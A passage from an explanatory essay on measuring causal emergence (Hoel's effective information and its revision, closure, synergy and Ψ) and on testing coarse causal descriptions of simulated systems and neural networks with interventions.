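Sufficiency is high if the cause reliably brings about the effect, and necessity is high if the effect rarely happens without the cause. In the loose light switch example from the first section, the light comes on with probability 0.9 when the switch is flipped up and 0.1 when it is flipped down. Flipping the switch up therefore has a sufficiency and a necessity of 0.9 for the light coming on.

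The choice of these two comes from earlier work. Comolatti and Hoel compared more than a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, statistics, psychology and other fields, including ones by David Lewis and Judea Pearl. They found that all combine sufficiency and necessity, or the closely related determinism and degeneracy, which they call the causal primitives. Causal emergence appeared across the measures, and *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* describes it as "relatively invariant" to the choice of intervention distribution. This partly answers the worry that the effect is peculiar to EI. But measures that share the same ingredients can be expected to behave alike, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a dozen independent confirmations would be.

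For a whole scale, Hoel averages sufficiency and necessity over all transitions, adds the two averages and subtracts 1. He also uses a version with determinism and degeneracy:

CP = determinism − degeneracy.

This version of CP (causal primitives) is the original theory's effectiveness under another name. The revised theory drops the factor log₂ n.

Hoel also gives up the search for a single best scale in the revision. He orders a system's scales along a path from the microscale upwards, merging some states at each step, and credits each scale with any gain in CP over the previous one. In one of his eight-state examples, four states have identical transition probabilities, and the microscale has a CP of 0.66. Merging those four states one after another raises the CP to 1, and further merging adds nothing. Hoel puts the total gain, and so the causal emergence, at 0.33.

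Hoel checks that a macroscale describes the system accurately before scoring it. He starts an imaginary walker in every state, follows it for five steps at both scales, and discards the macroscale if the probabilities at the two scales ever differ.

Two systems with similar total gains can differ in how those gains spread across scales, and Hoel measures the spread with an entropy that he calls emergent complexity. If step i supplies a share pᵢ of the total gain, then

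emergent complexity = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ).

Emergent complexity is zero if one step supplies the whole gain, and 2 bits if four steps contribute equally. Hoel compares two eight-state systems that both end up as two groups of four. In the first, the states within each group all behave alike, the last merger adds the most, and the emergent complexity is 1.67 bits. In the second, one state in each group behaves differently from the other three, so the largest gains come earlier, at intermediate scales, and the emergent complexity is 2.07 bits. The second system's total gain is smaller, at 0.13 compared with about 0.27 for the first.

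### From one path to every scale

Even a small system has many possible paths, and the result can depend on which one the researcher picks. In *Engineering Emergence*, Abel Jansma and Hoel avoid choosing a path by scoring every possible grouping. A scale counts as contributing only if its CP is higher than that of every finer scale below it.

One example applies the method to a system of five states: one that the system can leave but never enter, two that form a cycle, and two that it never leaves once it arrives. There are 52 ways to group five states, and only five of them contribute anything. The largest contribution comes from the grouping a person would probably choose, with the source, the cycle and the end states as three macrostates. In another example, with six states, the microscale has a CP of 0.63, a sensible division into three pairs has 0.84, and a poor grouping with the same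 number of macrostates has 0.13.

Jansma and Hoel also design systems in which emergence occurs at one chosen scale. They arrange states in a ring, where the system stays in its current state with probability 0.2 and moves to the next with probability 0.8. Merging part of the ring doesn't simplify its behaviour, but merging the whole ring produces a single state that always leads to itself. In one such system, only one macroscale out of 877 possible scales contributes to the emergence.

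For larger systems, they grew networks of 40 nodes and sampled the possible groupings. When new nodes had only a weak tendency to link to well-connected ones, the gains clustered near the microscale. When the tendency was strong, the gains clustered near the coarsest scale. They were most varied and widely spread close to the point between these regimes that produces scale-free networks, in which a few nodes have very many links.

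The method still needs a complete and correct transition matrix, and nobody has one for a brain or an economy. The contributions of the scales also don't generally add up to the highest possible CP, so they are not strictly shares of a fixed total. Jansma and Hoel also dropped the check for accuracy. They reported that this made no significant difference to their results, but they didn't show the data.

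### What the revision fixes

In Eberhardt and Lee's first system, states 1 and 2 lead to state 3 with different probabilities, so merging them fails the accuracy check. Without the check, merging them raises CP from 0.43 to 0.68, a much larger apparent gain than the 0.0001 bits that Eberhardt and Lee objected to. The single-path version of the theory therefore avoids the problem, while the version in *Engineering Emergence* makes it worse, at least for this system.

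The check also solves the cholesterol problem. A macrostate passes only if all its microstates have the same chance of leading to each macrostate, and then it doesn't matter how an intervention mixes them. Total cholesterol would fail, because HDL and LDL lead to different outcomes. But real systems rarely satisfy the condition exactly, so researchers applying the theory to them have to decide how much inaccuracy to tolerate.

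The revised theory also favours the same grouping over both one and two steps in the example about time. Merging states 1 and 2 raises CP from 0.18 to 0.31 over one step and from 0.033 to 0.049 over two. The order may still matter in other systems, since some may allow groupings over two steps that would be inaccurate over one.

The revision responds to Kim's argument by having each scale add whatever the finer ones lack, so macroscales no longer override the microscale. This comes closer to Aaronson's view that one event can have good explanations at several levels. Hoel still maintains that the gains are irreducible even when the macroscale itself is reducible. Dewhurst's objection applies here too, because a higher CP could reflect how well a description captures the system's causes rather than any new causal power.

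Hoel still recommends setting all states equally often at every scale, but says that the theory no longer needs this to detect emergence. The eight-state chain supports him. If the macro frequencies come from the micro ones, as Aaronson wanted, EI is 0.54 bits at both scales, but CP is 0.54/log₂ 8, or 0.18, at the microscale and 0.54/log₂ 2, or 0.54, at the macroscale. This gain has a different source from before. With matching frequencies, the macroscale has no more mutual information than the microscale, so CP can rise only because log₂ n is smaller.

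### Two blocks of four states

One of Hoel's examples isolates this effect. It has eight states in two blocks of four. From any state, the system moves with probability 1/4 to each of the four states in the same block, including the current one. Giving the eight states equal frequencies also gives the two blocks equal frequencies, so Aaronson's objection does not apply here.

At the microscale, every next state is equally likely overall, so degeneracy is 0. Knowing the present state leaves 2 of the 3 bits of uncertainty about the next state, so determinism is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. At the macroscale, each block always leads to itself, so determinism is 1 and degeneracy is 0.

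| | Eight states | Two blocks |
|---|---|---|
| EI | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| log₂ n | 3 | 1 |
| Effectiveness (CP) | 1/3 | 1 |

Effective information shows no causal emergence here, while the revised theory gives a gain of 2/3 when CP is calculated from determinism and degeneracy. When CP is calculated from sufficiency and necessity instead, it rises from 1/7 to 1, a gain of 6/7. The macroscale is stronger in both versions, but the size of the gain depends on which is used.

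Hoel thinks that EI misses a clear case of causal emergence. A defender of the revised theory can say that at the microscale no state is a good cause of any other. Putting the system in state 1 leads to state 2 only a quarter of the time, and three other states lead to state 2 just as often. At the level of blocks, being in block A is both sufficient and necessary for being in block A a moment later. On this view, if the question is how tightly causes and effects are linked, the macroscale is better and the amount of information is irrelevant. The microscale scores badly because it draws distinctions that make no difference to what happens next.

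A critic would reply that the macroscale gets the maximum score because it is scored on an easier prediction. Both descriptions predict the next block with certainty, and neither predicts which of the four states within that block comes next, but only the microscale's score is lowered for this. Splitting the microstates further also makes the gain larger. With 512 interchangeable states in each block, log₂ n is 10 and the microscale's effectiveness falls to 0.1, although the blocks behave exactly as before.

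In this example the two sides disagree about what to call the gain, but they would make the same forecasts. The choice matters more in a variation where Hoel gradually raises the probability that each state returns to itself until it reaches 1, at which point the microscale is perfectly reliable and the gain disappears. Halfway there, a state returns to itself with probability 0.625 and jumps to each of the other three in its block with probability 0.125. The microscale's EI is now 1.45 bits, while the blocks still have 1 bit, so grouping the states loses 0.45 bits about what happens next. Grouping also raises effectiveness from 0.48 to 1, which is a gain of 0.52 under the revised theory. Someone who only needs to forecast the block loses nothing by using the two-state description, but someone who needs the exact state would do better with all eight, even though the two-state description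 is causally stronger under the revised theory.

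## Other measures: self-contained macro processes and synergy

Effective information and its 2025 revision both measure how closely a macroscale's causes and effects are linked. Other researchers look for emergence in macro processes that follow their own rules (closure), or in information that several parts carry only together (synergy). Neither approach requires the macroscale to contain more information than the whole microscale, so neither conflicts with the data-processing inequality.

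### Causal states and the ε-machine

Rosas and colleagues base their theory of closure on computational mechanics, which describes a process by the memory someone needs to predict it. Take a device that prints 0s and 1s. After a 1 it always prints a 0, and after a 0 it prints either digit with equal probability. The device has countless possible histories, but only the last digit matters for a forecast. All histories that end in 0 therefore form one group, and all that end in 1 form another. These groups are called causal states. Two histories belong to the same causal state if

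P(future | history 1) = P(future | history 2) for every possible future.

The ε-machine (epsilon-machine) of a process consists of its causal states, the probabilities of moving between them, and the output that goes with each move. It is the smallest model that predicts as well as the full history does. *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025) measures the information a process stores by the entropy of its causal states. A third of the digits the device prints are 1s, so it stores 0.92 bits.

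"Causal" has a weaker meaning here than it does in measures based on do(x). Causal states come from observed sequences, and Rosas and colleagues say they support conclusions about interventions only if the observer has recorded everything relevant. The hall and porch lamps that share a timer would mislead an observer who hadn't recorded the timer. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) treats ε-machines as a special case of causal abstraction, which requires interventions on a high-level model to give the same results as the matching low-level ones.

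### Three kinds of closure

Let X be a micro process and Z a macro process whose value at each moment is f(X). The best model for forecasting Z from its own history alone is Z's ε-machine. Another model, which Rosas and colleagues call the υ-machine (upsilon-machine), forecasts Z from the history of X. It groups micro histories that give the same forecast for Z, so it keeps exactly the micro detail that matters for Z's future.

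Z is informationally closed if the micro history adds nothing to the forecast:

I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z).

Z is causally closed if its ε-machine and its υ-machine have matching states. Every micro difference that affects Z's future then also shows up in Z, so someone can steer Z by setting Z, without checking the micro details. Z is computationally closed if merging states in X's ε-machine produces Z's ε-machine. A macro theory can then be derived by simplifying the micro theory.

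Rosas and colleagues prove that informational and causal closure always occur together, even though requiring equal amounts of information sounds weaker than requiring matching states. They also prove that both imply computational closure. The reverse does not hold, since a macro process can be computationally closed even when micro detail would improve its forecast. Unlike the other two, computational closure can also depend on how often the system visits each state.

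For the Markov chains in the earlier sections, a grouping is closed if it passes the accuracy check of causal emergence 2.0. Mathematicians call this property strong lumpability and already have algorithms for finding such groupings.

One of the paper's case studies is the Ehrenfest model, a simple picture of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, one of n molecules comes up at random and moves to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the left chamber, then

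P(count falls by one) = qz/n

P(count rises by one) = q(n − z)/n.

These formulas depend on the present state only through z, so the count is closed. With 40 molecules there are 2⁴⁰ microstates, or about a trillion, but only 41 possible counts. Knowing where each molecule is would not improve a forecast of the count, and a 41-state model simulates the count exactly.

A small change can break closure. Suppose one of the 40 molecules sticks to the wall and never moves. When the left chamber contains a single molecule, the count can fall only if that molecule is not the stuck one, so knowing which molecule it is improves the forecast.

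The original model is closed because its molecules are interchangeable. Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, proves a general version of this: if a symmetry leaves the rules of a memoryless system unchanged, grouping the states it turns into one another gives a closed macroscale. He tested the idea on a Hopfield network, a simple neural network that stores patterns and settles into one of them. Its 400 neurons stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and mirror image. Groupings based on symmetry, such as "which letter, in any orientation", predicted their own value 250 steps later much better than random groupings of the same size. The test compares only coarse descriptions, so it doesn't show that any of them predicts better than the full state of the network.

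Few real systems are exactly closed, so it helps to measure how far a macro process is from closure. Lionel Barnett and Anil Seth proposed one such measure, dynamical independence, in 2021. A macro process is dynamically independent if the micro process does not help predict it. An earlier paper, *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010), suggested searching for macro variables by minimising the Granger causality from micro to macro, which is how much adding the micro history to the macro history improves a forecast. Zhang, Tao and colleagues wrote in *Dynamical Reversibility and A New Theory of Causal Emergence based on SVD* (2024) that researchers had so far applied dynamical independence only to linear systems.

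### Unique, redundant and synergistic information

Partial information decomposition splits what several sources reveal about a target into different kinds of information. For two sources,

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

If both sources are copies of one coin toss and Y is the result of that toss, their information about Y is redundant. If Y copies X₁ and X₂ is an unrelated coin toss, the information is unique to X₁. If Y records whether two separate coin tosses match, neither toss alone gives any information about Y, but together they determine it, so there is one bit of synergy.

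Mutual information supplies only three equations for these four unknowns, so researchers have to define one of the terms separately. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) describe a common choice, which is to set the redundancy to the smaller of I(X₁;Y) and I(X₂;Y). If X₁ and X₂ are independent coin tosses and Y lists both results, one would expect each toss to contribute one unique bit, but this rule gives one redundant bit and one synergistic bit. Other definitions have their own problems, and some of the properties researchers want are incompatible. The number of terms also grows so fast with the number of sources that Riedl and Rosas call the full decomposition intractable for six or more. Studies of language models have computed synergy only for pairs of components.

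Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, use the decomposition to define causal emergence. A macro variable is emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no single part carries. They prove that a system can have such a variable only if its parts carry synergy about the future, and that it always has one if they do. They also give a practical criterion that avoids the choice of a redundancy measure:

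Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(part j now; V later).

Ψ is the information that the macro variable V carries about its own future, minus the information that each part carries about that future. If Ψ is positive, V is emergent under any definition of redundancy that meets a few basic conditions. The calculation uses only pairs of variables, so computing time grows in proportion to the number of parts.

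They tried the criterion on Conway's Game of Life, with two moving patterns set to collide on a 15 × 15 board. V recorded which types of pattern were present, and the game ran for 1,000 steps. The information between V at the start and V at the end was 0.99, and Ψ was 0.58. The patterns therefore predict the outcome of the collision better than the individual cells do, even when the information from each cell is added up. But someone who knows the whole board can work out V and predict at least as well.

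A negative Ψ doesn't rule out emergence, because the criterion subtracts shared information once for every part that carries it. In a simulated flock of ten birds, with the centre of the flock as V, Ψ was positive when the birds kept a moderate distance from one another. The criterion failed to detect emergence when they kept far apart, because the flock broke up and its centre became hard to predict. It also failed when the birds did not avoid each other at all. The centre was then very predictable, but each bird's position gave much the same information about it, and the criterion subtracted that information ten times.

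### Three units and their parity

*Reconciling emergences* gives an example that distinguishes the measures well. A system has three units, each on or off, and its parity is even or odd, matching the number of units that are on. At each step the parity stays the same with probability 0.9, and the system moves to one of the four states with the resulting parity, chosen at random.

If an experimenter sets all eight states equally often, the next state has 3 bits of entropy. Knowing the present state leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the next parity and 2 bits about which of four states will occur, so

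EI(micro) = 3 − 2.47 = 0.53 bits

EI(parity) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

Effective information therefore shows no causal emergence. Both parities have four microstates, so Aaronson's objection to unequal frequencies doesn't apply. Effectiveness, which causal emergence 2.0 uses, rises from 0.53/3 ≈ 0.18 to 0.53/1 = 0.53.

*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* defines predictive efficiency as information about the future divided by the memory that a description requires. Tracking all three units requires storing 3 bits to gain 0.53 bits about the future, while tracking parity provides the same information with only 1 bit stored. In this system the two ratios equal the effectiveness at each scale, so the rise in effectiveness reflects the smaller memory needed for the same prediction.

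Parity is closed, because it changes with probability 0.1 whichever units are on. All states with the same parity have the same probabilities for what follows, so the full system's ε-machine also has just two causal states, even and odd, and parity predicts the units' future as well as their full state does.

A single unit gives no information about parity, because the other two are equally likely to make the total even or odd. Two units together give none either. The criterion therefore has no single-unit information to subtract, and Ψ is 0.53 bits. Parity also does not help to predict any single unit. Rosas and colleagues call this causal decoupling, in which a collective property predicts itself without affecting any particular part. If parity instead determined the next state of one unit, they would call it downward causation.

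Closure and synergy can occur without a gain in effectiveness. One example is a ring of five cells in which each cell is on at the next step if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are on now. Every state has one successor and one predecessor, so the microscale is already perfectly effective. Each cell counts towards three of the new values, an odd number, so the parity of the number of cells that are on never changes.

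| Measure | What it tells a researcher | Three noisy units | Ring of five cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| EI | How many bits setting the state gives about the next state | 0.53 at both scales | 5 for the cells, 1 for parity |
| Effectiveness | How close this is to the maximum for that number of states | Rises from 0.18 to 0.53 | 1 at both scales |
| Closure | Whether the details of the units improve a forecast of parity | They don't | They don't |
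| Ψ | How far parity's information about its own future exceeds the sum for single units | 0.53 bits | 1 bit |

Synergy also depends on the choice of parts. The same eight states of the noisy system can be described by their parity and the values of the first two units, which together determine the third. Parity is then one of the parts and carries all 0.53 bits by itself, so Ψ falls to zero. The other measures in the table don't change, because they depend only on the states and how they are grouped. The choice of parts matters for a neural network, where the parts could be single neurons or directions in the activations.

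### Whether closure shows a causal contribution

Hoel objects that closure shows only that a macroscale is a valid description. In his example of eight states that never change, two groups of four are closed but causally no stronger than the single states. The ring of five cells also supports this objection. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* notes that merging all states into one always gives a consistent description, so it treats closure as a requirement for a macroscale, not as evidence of emergence.

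A closure theorist can reply that the theory also classifies the computations of the macroscales it accepts. Rosas and colleagues point out that pure noise is closed, since no history helps to predict it. But its ε-machine has a single state, so they class it as computationally trivial, along with the description that merges everything. They also count two copies of one process as the same computation. Hoel's two groups of four are not trivial by this standard, because they store one of the system's three bits. The groups add nothing to the microscale, but the theory doesn't require them to. According to the theory, someone can predict and control this part of the system while ignoring the rest.

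A further reply is that a gain in causal strength can be misleading without closure. Causal emergence 2.0 needs its accuracy check to exclude mergers like the one in Eberhardt and Lee's system, so Hoel also relies on something close to closure. The dispute is about whether closure is enough. Closure is more useful than a gain in causal strength for forecasting a macro variable, because it guarantees that leaving out the details doesn't make the forecast less accurate.

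Hoel also objects that synergy and dynamical independence rely on mutual information, which depends on the data and is zero for a system that always starts in the same state. *Reconciling emergences* criticizes EI for the opposite reason, that it gives weight to transitions the system may never make. In the system of three noisy units, this disagreement has no effect because the system naturally visits all its states equally often.

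### Estimating the measures in large systems

Zhang and colleagues avoid the search for the grouping with the highest EI by using the singular values of the transition matrix. A matrix acts on a set of independent patterns, and each singular value gives the strength with which it passes one of them on. A value of zero means that the pattern disappears after one step. If r of the N singular values are above zero, and Γ is their sum, then

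gain = Γ × (1/r − 1/N).

The gain is the average singular value over the patterns that survive minus the average over all patterns. The system of three noisy units has singular values of 1 and 0.8 and six zeros, so its gain is 1.8 × (1/2 − 1/8) = 0.675. EI shows no gain for this system, so the method agrees with effectiveness here rather than with EI.

Measured matrices rarely have singular values of exactly zero, so the researcher has to choose a threshold. In one example, Zhang and colleagues found four non-zero values and a gain of 0.75. After adding a little noise, they ignored values below 0.2, which again left four, and the gain was 0.69. They also found that EI tends to rise with the logarithm of Γ in simulated systems, which supports using singular values as a quick guide to EI.

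The size of the gain is harder to interpret. For the ring of six AND gates from the original theory, the formula gives 2.23, but the actual macroscale raises the average singular value from 0.32 to 1, the maximum for any transition matrix, which is a gain of only 0.68. A system that jumps completely at random among four states has one non-zero singular value, equal to 1, and so a gain of 0.75, even though its EI is zero at every scale. The method also needs the full transition matrix, which for 30 on/off units has about 10¹⁸ entries. It avoids searching through groupings, but it still requires listing every state, and a separate clustering step has to find the groups.

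Ψ doesn't need a transition matrix, but it can fail to detect emergence when units carry redundant information. Suppose we add three more units to the three noisy ones. The new units are always all on or all off, and they keep their common state with probability 0.9. Let V consist of the parity of the first trio and the common state of the second. V carries 1.06 bits about its own future. Each unit in the first trio carries no information about that future on its own, but each unit in the second carries the same 0.53 bits, which Ψ subtracts three times. Ψ is therefore 1.06 − 1.59 = −0.53, so the criterion doesn't detect the synergy that is still present in the first trio.

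Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, add back the information that Ψ subtracts too often. Their simplest correction, for n parts, is

corrected Ψ = Ψ + (n − 1) × (information about V's future that all n parts share).

They tested it on simulated flocks and on six groups of ten ayu, a Japanese fish, filmed from above in a shallow tank. V was the centre of the group.

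| Group of ten | Original Ψ | Corrected Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Flock with no avoidance | −1.39 | 0.66 |
| Flock with moderate avoidance | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Fish | −0.01 | 0.98 |

With the correction, the criterion detects emergence in the tight flock and in the fish, where the original found none. But the correction accounts only for information that every part shares. In the example with two trios, the first trio shares nothing with the second, so the correction is zero and Ψ stays at −0.53. Sas and colleagues give further corrections for information shared by smaller groups. One that goes down to groups of three would bring Ψ to the right value, 0.53 bits, but the number of terms grows quickly as the groups get smaller.

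The corrected estimators also require a choice of redundancy measure, which the original criterion does not. Sas and colleagues use the minimum rule, which Riedl and Rosas describe as an upper limit on redundancy, so the correction can be too large. For example, suppose two independent light switches never move, each is equally likely to be up or down, and V is both positions. Ψ is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, which is correct because the switches are unrelated. Under the minimum rule, however, they count as sharing one bit, and the corrected Ψ rises to 1. For the fish, almost all of the corrected score comes from multiplying an estimate of the shared information, about 0.11, by nine. Sas and colleagues cite evidence that the minimum rule behaves much like other measures when the data are normally distributed, so the error may be smaller for such data, but nobody knows the true amount of synergy in a school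 of fish.

Both versions of the criterion also depend on the researcher's choice of V. In the example with two trios, using only the first trio's parity as V gives 0.53 bits without any correction.

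## Testing coarse descriptions on simulated systems with known answers

Causal abstraction tests specific claims about how macro variables affect one another, for example that a network first compares two objects and then uses the result. It does this by comparing the effects of matching interventions at the micro and macro levels. Effective information, closure and synergy each measure some property of a macroscale, but they don't test such claims. Researchers can check how well causal abstraction tests work by running them on simulated systems whose correct high-level description they already know.

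### Matching interventions at two levels

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each one's value, which an intervention overrides. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, take their example from a puzzle that psychologists give to infants and animals. It shows two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. With each object coded as 0 or 1, the high-level model has three rules:

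B₁ = 1 if x₁ = x₂, otherwise 0

B₂ = 1 if x₃ = x₄, otherwise 0

C = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0.

The low-level system is a small neural network. Its first layer has four neurons:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃).

With a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₃ + h₄, the later layers compute the output

y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

The map between the levels assigns a separate group of neurons to each high-level variable. B₁ gets h₁ and h₂, B₂ gets h₃ and h₄, and C gets y. The map leaves out the neurons of the second layer. B₁ is 1 if h₁ and h₂ are equal, and C is 1 if y is 0. Interventions translate the same way, so setting h₁ to 1 and h₂ to 0 corresponds to do(B₁ = 0).

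If τ translates states and ω translates interventions, the requirement for every low-level intervention i that has a match is

τ(low-level result under i) = high-level result under ω(i).

Intervening and then abstracting must give the same result as abstracting and then intervening. For the input 1, 1, 0, 0, both pairs match, so y is 0 and C is 1. Setting h₁ to 1 and h₂ to 0 makes y = 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which translates to C = 0. At the high level, do(B₁ = 0) leaves B₂ at 1, and C is again 0. Setting h₁ to 0 and h₂ to 1 also corresponds to do(B₁ = 0) and gives the same result. Because all low-level interventions that correspond to the same high-level intervention must give the same high-level result, the requirement excludes ambiguous interventions such as "raise total cholesterol", the example Eberhardt and Lee used against effective information.

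The coarse description no longer matches the network if someone sets both h₁ and h₂ to 1. Because the two values are equal, B₁ should be 1 and C should stay at 1, but the network outputs 0.02, which means C = 0. No input activates both neurons, and the definition allows a map that covers only the values some input produces.

### Interchange interventions

One way to stay within those values is to copy them from another run. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure, called an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations of the neurons that stand for B₁. The researcher then runs the network on a different input, the base, replaces those neurons' activations with the recorded ones, and lets the rest of the network continue. In the high-level model, the researcher likewise copies the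 source's value of B₁ into the base run. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which both levels give the same output.

Geiger and colleagues built a larger network by hand for the same puzzle, with a triangle, a square and a pentagon as the possible objects. The network has 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 combinations of one base and one source, and 531,441 combinations of one base and two sources, one for each comparison. The high-level model matched the network on every combination.

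Trained networks usually spread a variable over many neurons that also carry other information. In a network trained on the puzzle, researchers found no separate groups of neurons that stood for the two comparisons, but they did find a match after rotating the activations. Rotation replaces the neurons with new axes, each a weighted sum of the original neurons' activations. Distributed alignment search learns the rotation by gradient descent, adjusting it in small steps that bring the network's outputs under interchange interventions closer to the high-level model's. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, credits the method with making interchange interventions practical in large language models.

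### Ten systems and more than thirty scores

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Maxime Méloux, Tiago Pimentel and two colleagues compared ways of scoring high-level descriptions. They chose ten simulated systems with accepted high-level descriptions and wrote the map between the levels by hand. They then made broken versions by changing the description, the map or the system.

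| Low-level system | Correct high-level description | One of the broken versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gas of 128 particles | Ideal gas law | Wrong exponent for temperature |
| Individual predators and prey | Lotka–Volterra population equations | Prey reproduce 1.5 times too fast |
| 1,000 particles diffusing along a line | Heat equation | No diffusion |
| Vibrating lattice of 16 × 16 points | Heat equation in two dimensions | Diffusion ten times too fast |
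| Magnetic spins on simulated atoms | Ising model of a magnet | Coupling between spins doubled |
| Transformer compiled from a program | The program, which ranks numbers | Ranks reversed |
| Gene network in six cells of a fly embryo | A signal in one cell switches on a gene in its neighbours | Wrong cells treated as the neighbours |
| Wires of a two-bit adder | Arithmetic on whole numbers | OR in place of "one or the other but not both" |
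| Transistor voltages in a small adder | Logic gates | The same substitution |
| MOS 6502 microprocessor | Logic gates or machine instructions | One bit stuck at 0 |

The transformer is the same kind of network that underlies language models, but a compiler called Tracr produced its weights directly from a short program instead of training it on data. The correct description is therefore known for certain.

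Méloux and colleagues tried more than thirty scores. Some compare the outputs of the two levels on ordinary inputs, such as mean squared error. Others compare how the outputs respond when the inputs change, or measure what information the system's internal states contain. The causal scores are computed by intervening on both levels. With all scores scaled from 0 to 1, a good score should be at most 0.10 for a correct description and at least 0.15 for a broken description.

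The scores based on causal abstraction were best at separating correct descriptions from broken ones, and they worked on every system. Several information-theoretic scores gave high errors even to correct descriptions. Others accepted many broken ones, and some applied to only a few of the systems.

The benchmark's scores did not include effective information or its 2025 revision, so the results are not direct evidence against Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi's measure. The paper cites them only in its introduction. The measure would also suit the benchmark poorly, because it ranks groupings after deriving the macro rules from the microscale, while the benchmark tests proposed rules. In the gene network, the correct rule is that the target gene is on when the signal is on, and one broken version reverses this. Both rules are perfectly reliable and have 1 bit of effective information, so identifying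 the correct one also requires comparing the rules with the system.

### Errors that ordinary data hide

The causal abstraction error, which Méloux and colleagues designed, did best. In each trial, a computer sets randomly chosen macro variables to random values, finds micro values that match, runs both levels and measures the distance between the results. The error is the average distance over many trials. In some trials, the computer also overwrites the micro variables that the high-level description omits with random values. If leaving them out is correct, this should not change the result, so any change adds to the error.

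To see which scores catch subtle mistakes, they built six small systems with descriptions that are wrong but look right on ordinary data. They compared three versions of the causal test:

| Mistake in the description | Interchange intervention accuracy | Causal abstraction error, left-out variables untouched | Full causal abstraction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a resource that changes the final number of prey | Missed | Missed | Caught |
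| Leaves out two variables that form a backup path to the output | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Has a wrong middle step and a later error that cancels it | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Treats a mere correlate of the output as its cause | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Is wrong only for a middle value that no input produces | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Treats a real cause of the output as a mere correlate | Missed | Caught | Caught |

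None of the observational, functional or information-theoretic scores caught mistakes consistently across the six.

Output data are not enough to test a coarse description, because errors in its steps can cancel. Suppose the true system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the wrong description has m = 3x and then z = (2/3)m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3 for every input. If an experimenter sets m to 6, however, the true z is 9 and the description predicts 7. Interchange interventions do not detect this error because each level copies its own value of m from another run. With x = 4 in the source run, the true system copies m = 8 and the description copies m = 12, and both give z = 11.

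Two other results for interchange intervention accuracy are puzzling. The score detected the mistake involving a middle value that no input produces, even though copying from ordinary runs should not reach that value without noise. It missed the mistake in the last row, even though copying the middle value there changes the true output but not the predicted one, which should have exposed the mistake. These two results may depend more on implementation details than on the method.

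The benchmark supports intervening on systems rather than only comparing their outputs, but its evidence for testing left-out variables is narrow, because at most two of the ten systems have any (the paper's appendices are inconsistent about one of them). That evidence comes mainly from the first two rows of the table above. Several of the maps are also trivial. For example, the gas simulation already outputs pressure, volume and temperature, and its map leaves them unchanged. A causal score also had an advantage because, according to the paper, the six mistakes are the kind that causal abstraction is meant to detect.

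### Why rare errors are expensive to find

For most of the systems, about 30 random interventions were enough to tell the correct description from a broken one. The number depends on how often the mistake matters. A description that is wrong on a fraction p of inputs survives n random tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of exposing it, a tester needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p when p is small.

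Méloux and colleagues checked this on compiled transformers that rank the numbers in a sequence. Their wrong description ranks the first number highest whenever it is actually the lowest, which happens in one out of every ℓ sequences of ℓ different numbers. The formula gives about 4 tests for sequences of two numbers and 43 for sequences of fifteen, and the number they measured also rose in proportion to sequence length. The transformers grew with the sequences, so the experiment does not separate the effect of length from that of network size, but the formula does not include network size.

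Finding an error that a description makes once in a million inputs would take about three million random tests, which matters when looking for rare failures in deployed models. Averaging can hide rare errors even after a test has found them. If a description is completely wrong on 1% of inputs and right on the rest, its average error is 0.01, far below the benchmark's limit of 0.10 for a correct description. Someone worried about rare harm should therefore look at the worst error as well as the average.

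The 3/p figure assumes the tester chooses inputs blindly. A tester who suspected the mistake about the first number could expose it with a single sequence. Méloux and colleagues leave methods for choosing better tests to future work.

### A flexible map can fit almost anything

All of these tests start with a known map between the levels. In a trained network, researchers have to find the map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map may use any reversible function of each layer's activations, any algorithm for a task passes the interchange test on any network that solves the task, which makes the test worthless.

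The theorem also assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can. No two inputs may produce the same activations in any layer, and each layer must have some activations that lead to each possible output. The network must also have enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order. Sutter and colleagues argue that real language models come close to meeting these conditions.

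The result is less surprising given that the activations identify the input, which lets such a map work like a lookup table. It can pair the activations for each input with whatever value the algorithm would have computed, and pair each intervention with activations that happen to make the network give the required answer. The map can therefore implement the algorithm even if the network does not.

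Sutter and colleagues also showed that computers can learn such maps in practice. They used Pythia, a family of small language models, and sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to a café. Ben gave a cup to", where the next word should be "Anna". The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and picks the person who is not giving. With a flexible non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% on untrained models with random weights. The map also fitted the two smallest trained models, with 31 and 70 million parameters, although neither can do the task.

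The results were different when the map was restricted to rotations. For the model with 410 million parameters, accuracy under a rotation rose during training roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, and came close to perfect only at the end. But accuracy under a rotation was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, so even with a rotation, some of the success must have come from fitting the map.

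Researchers have proposed several restrictions:

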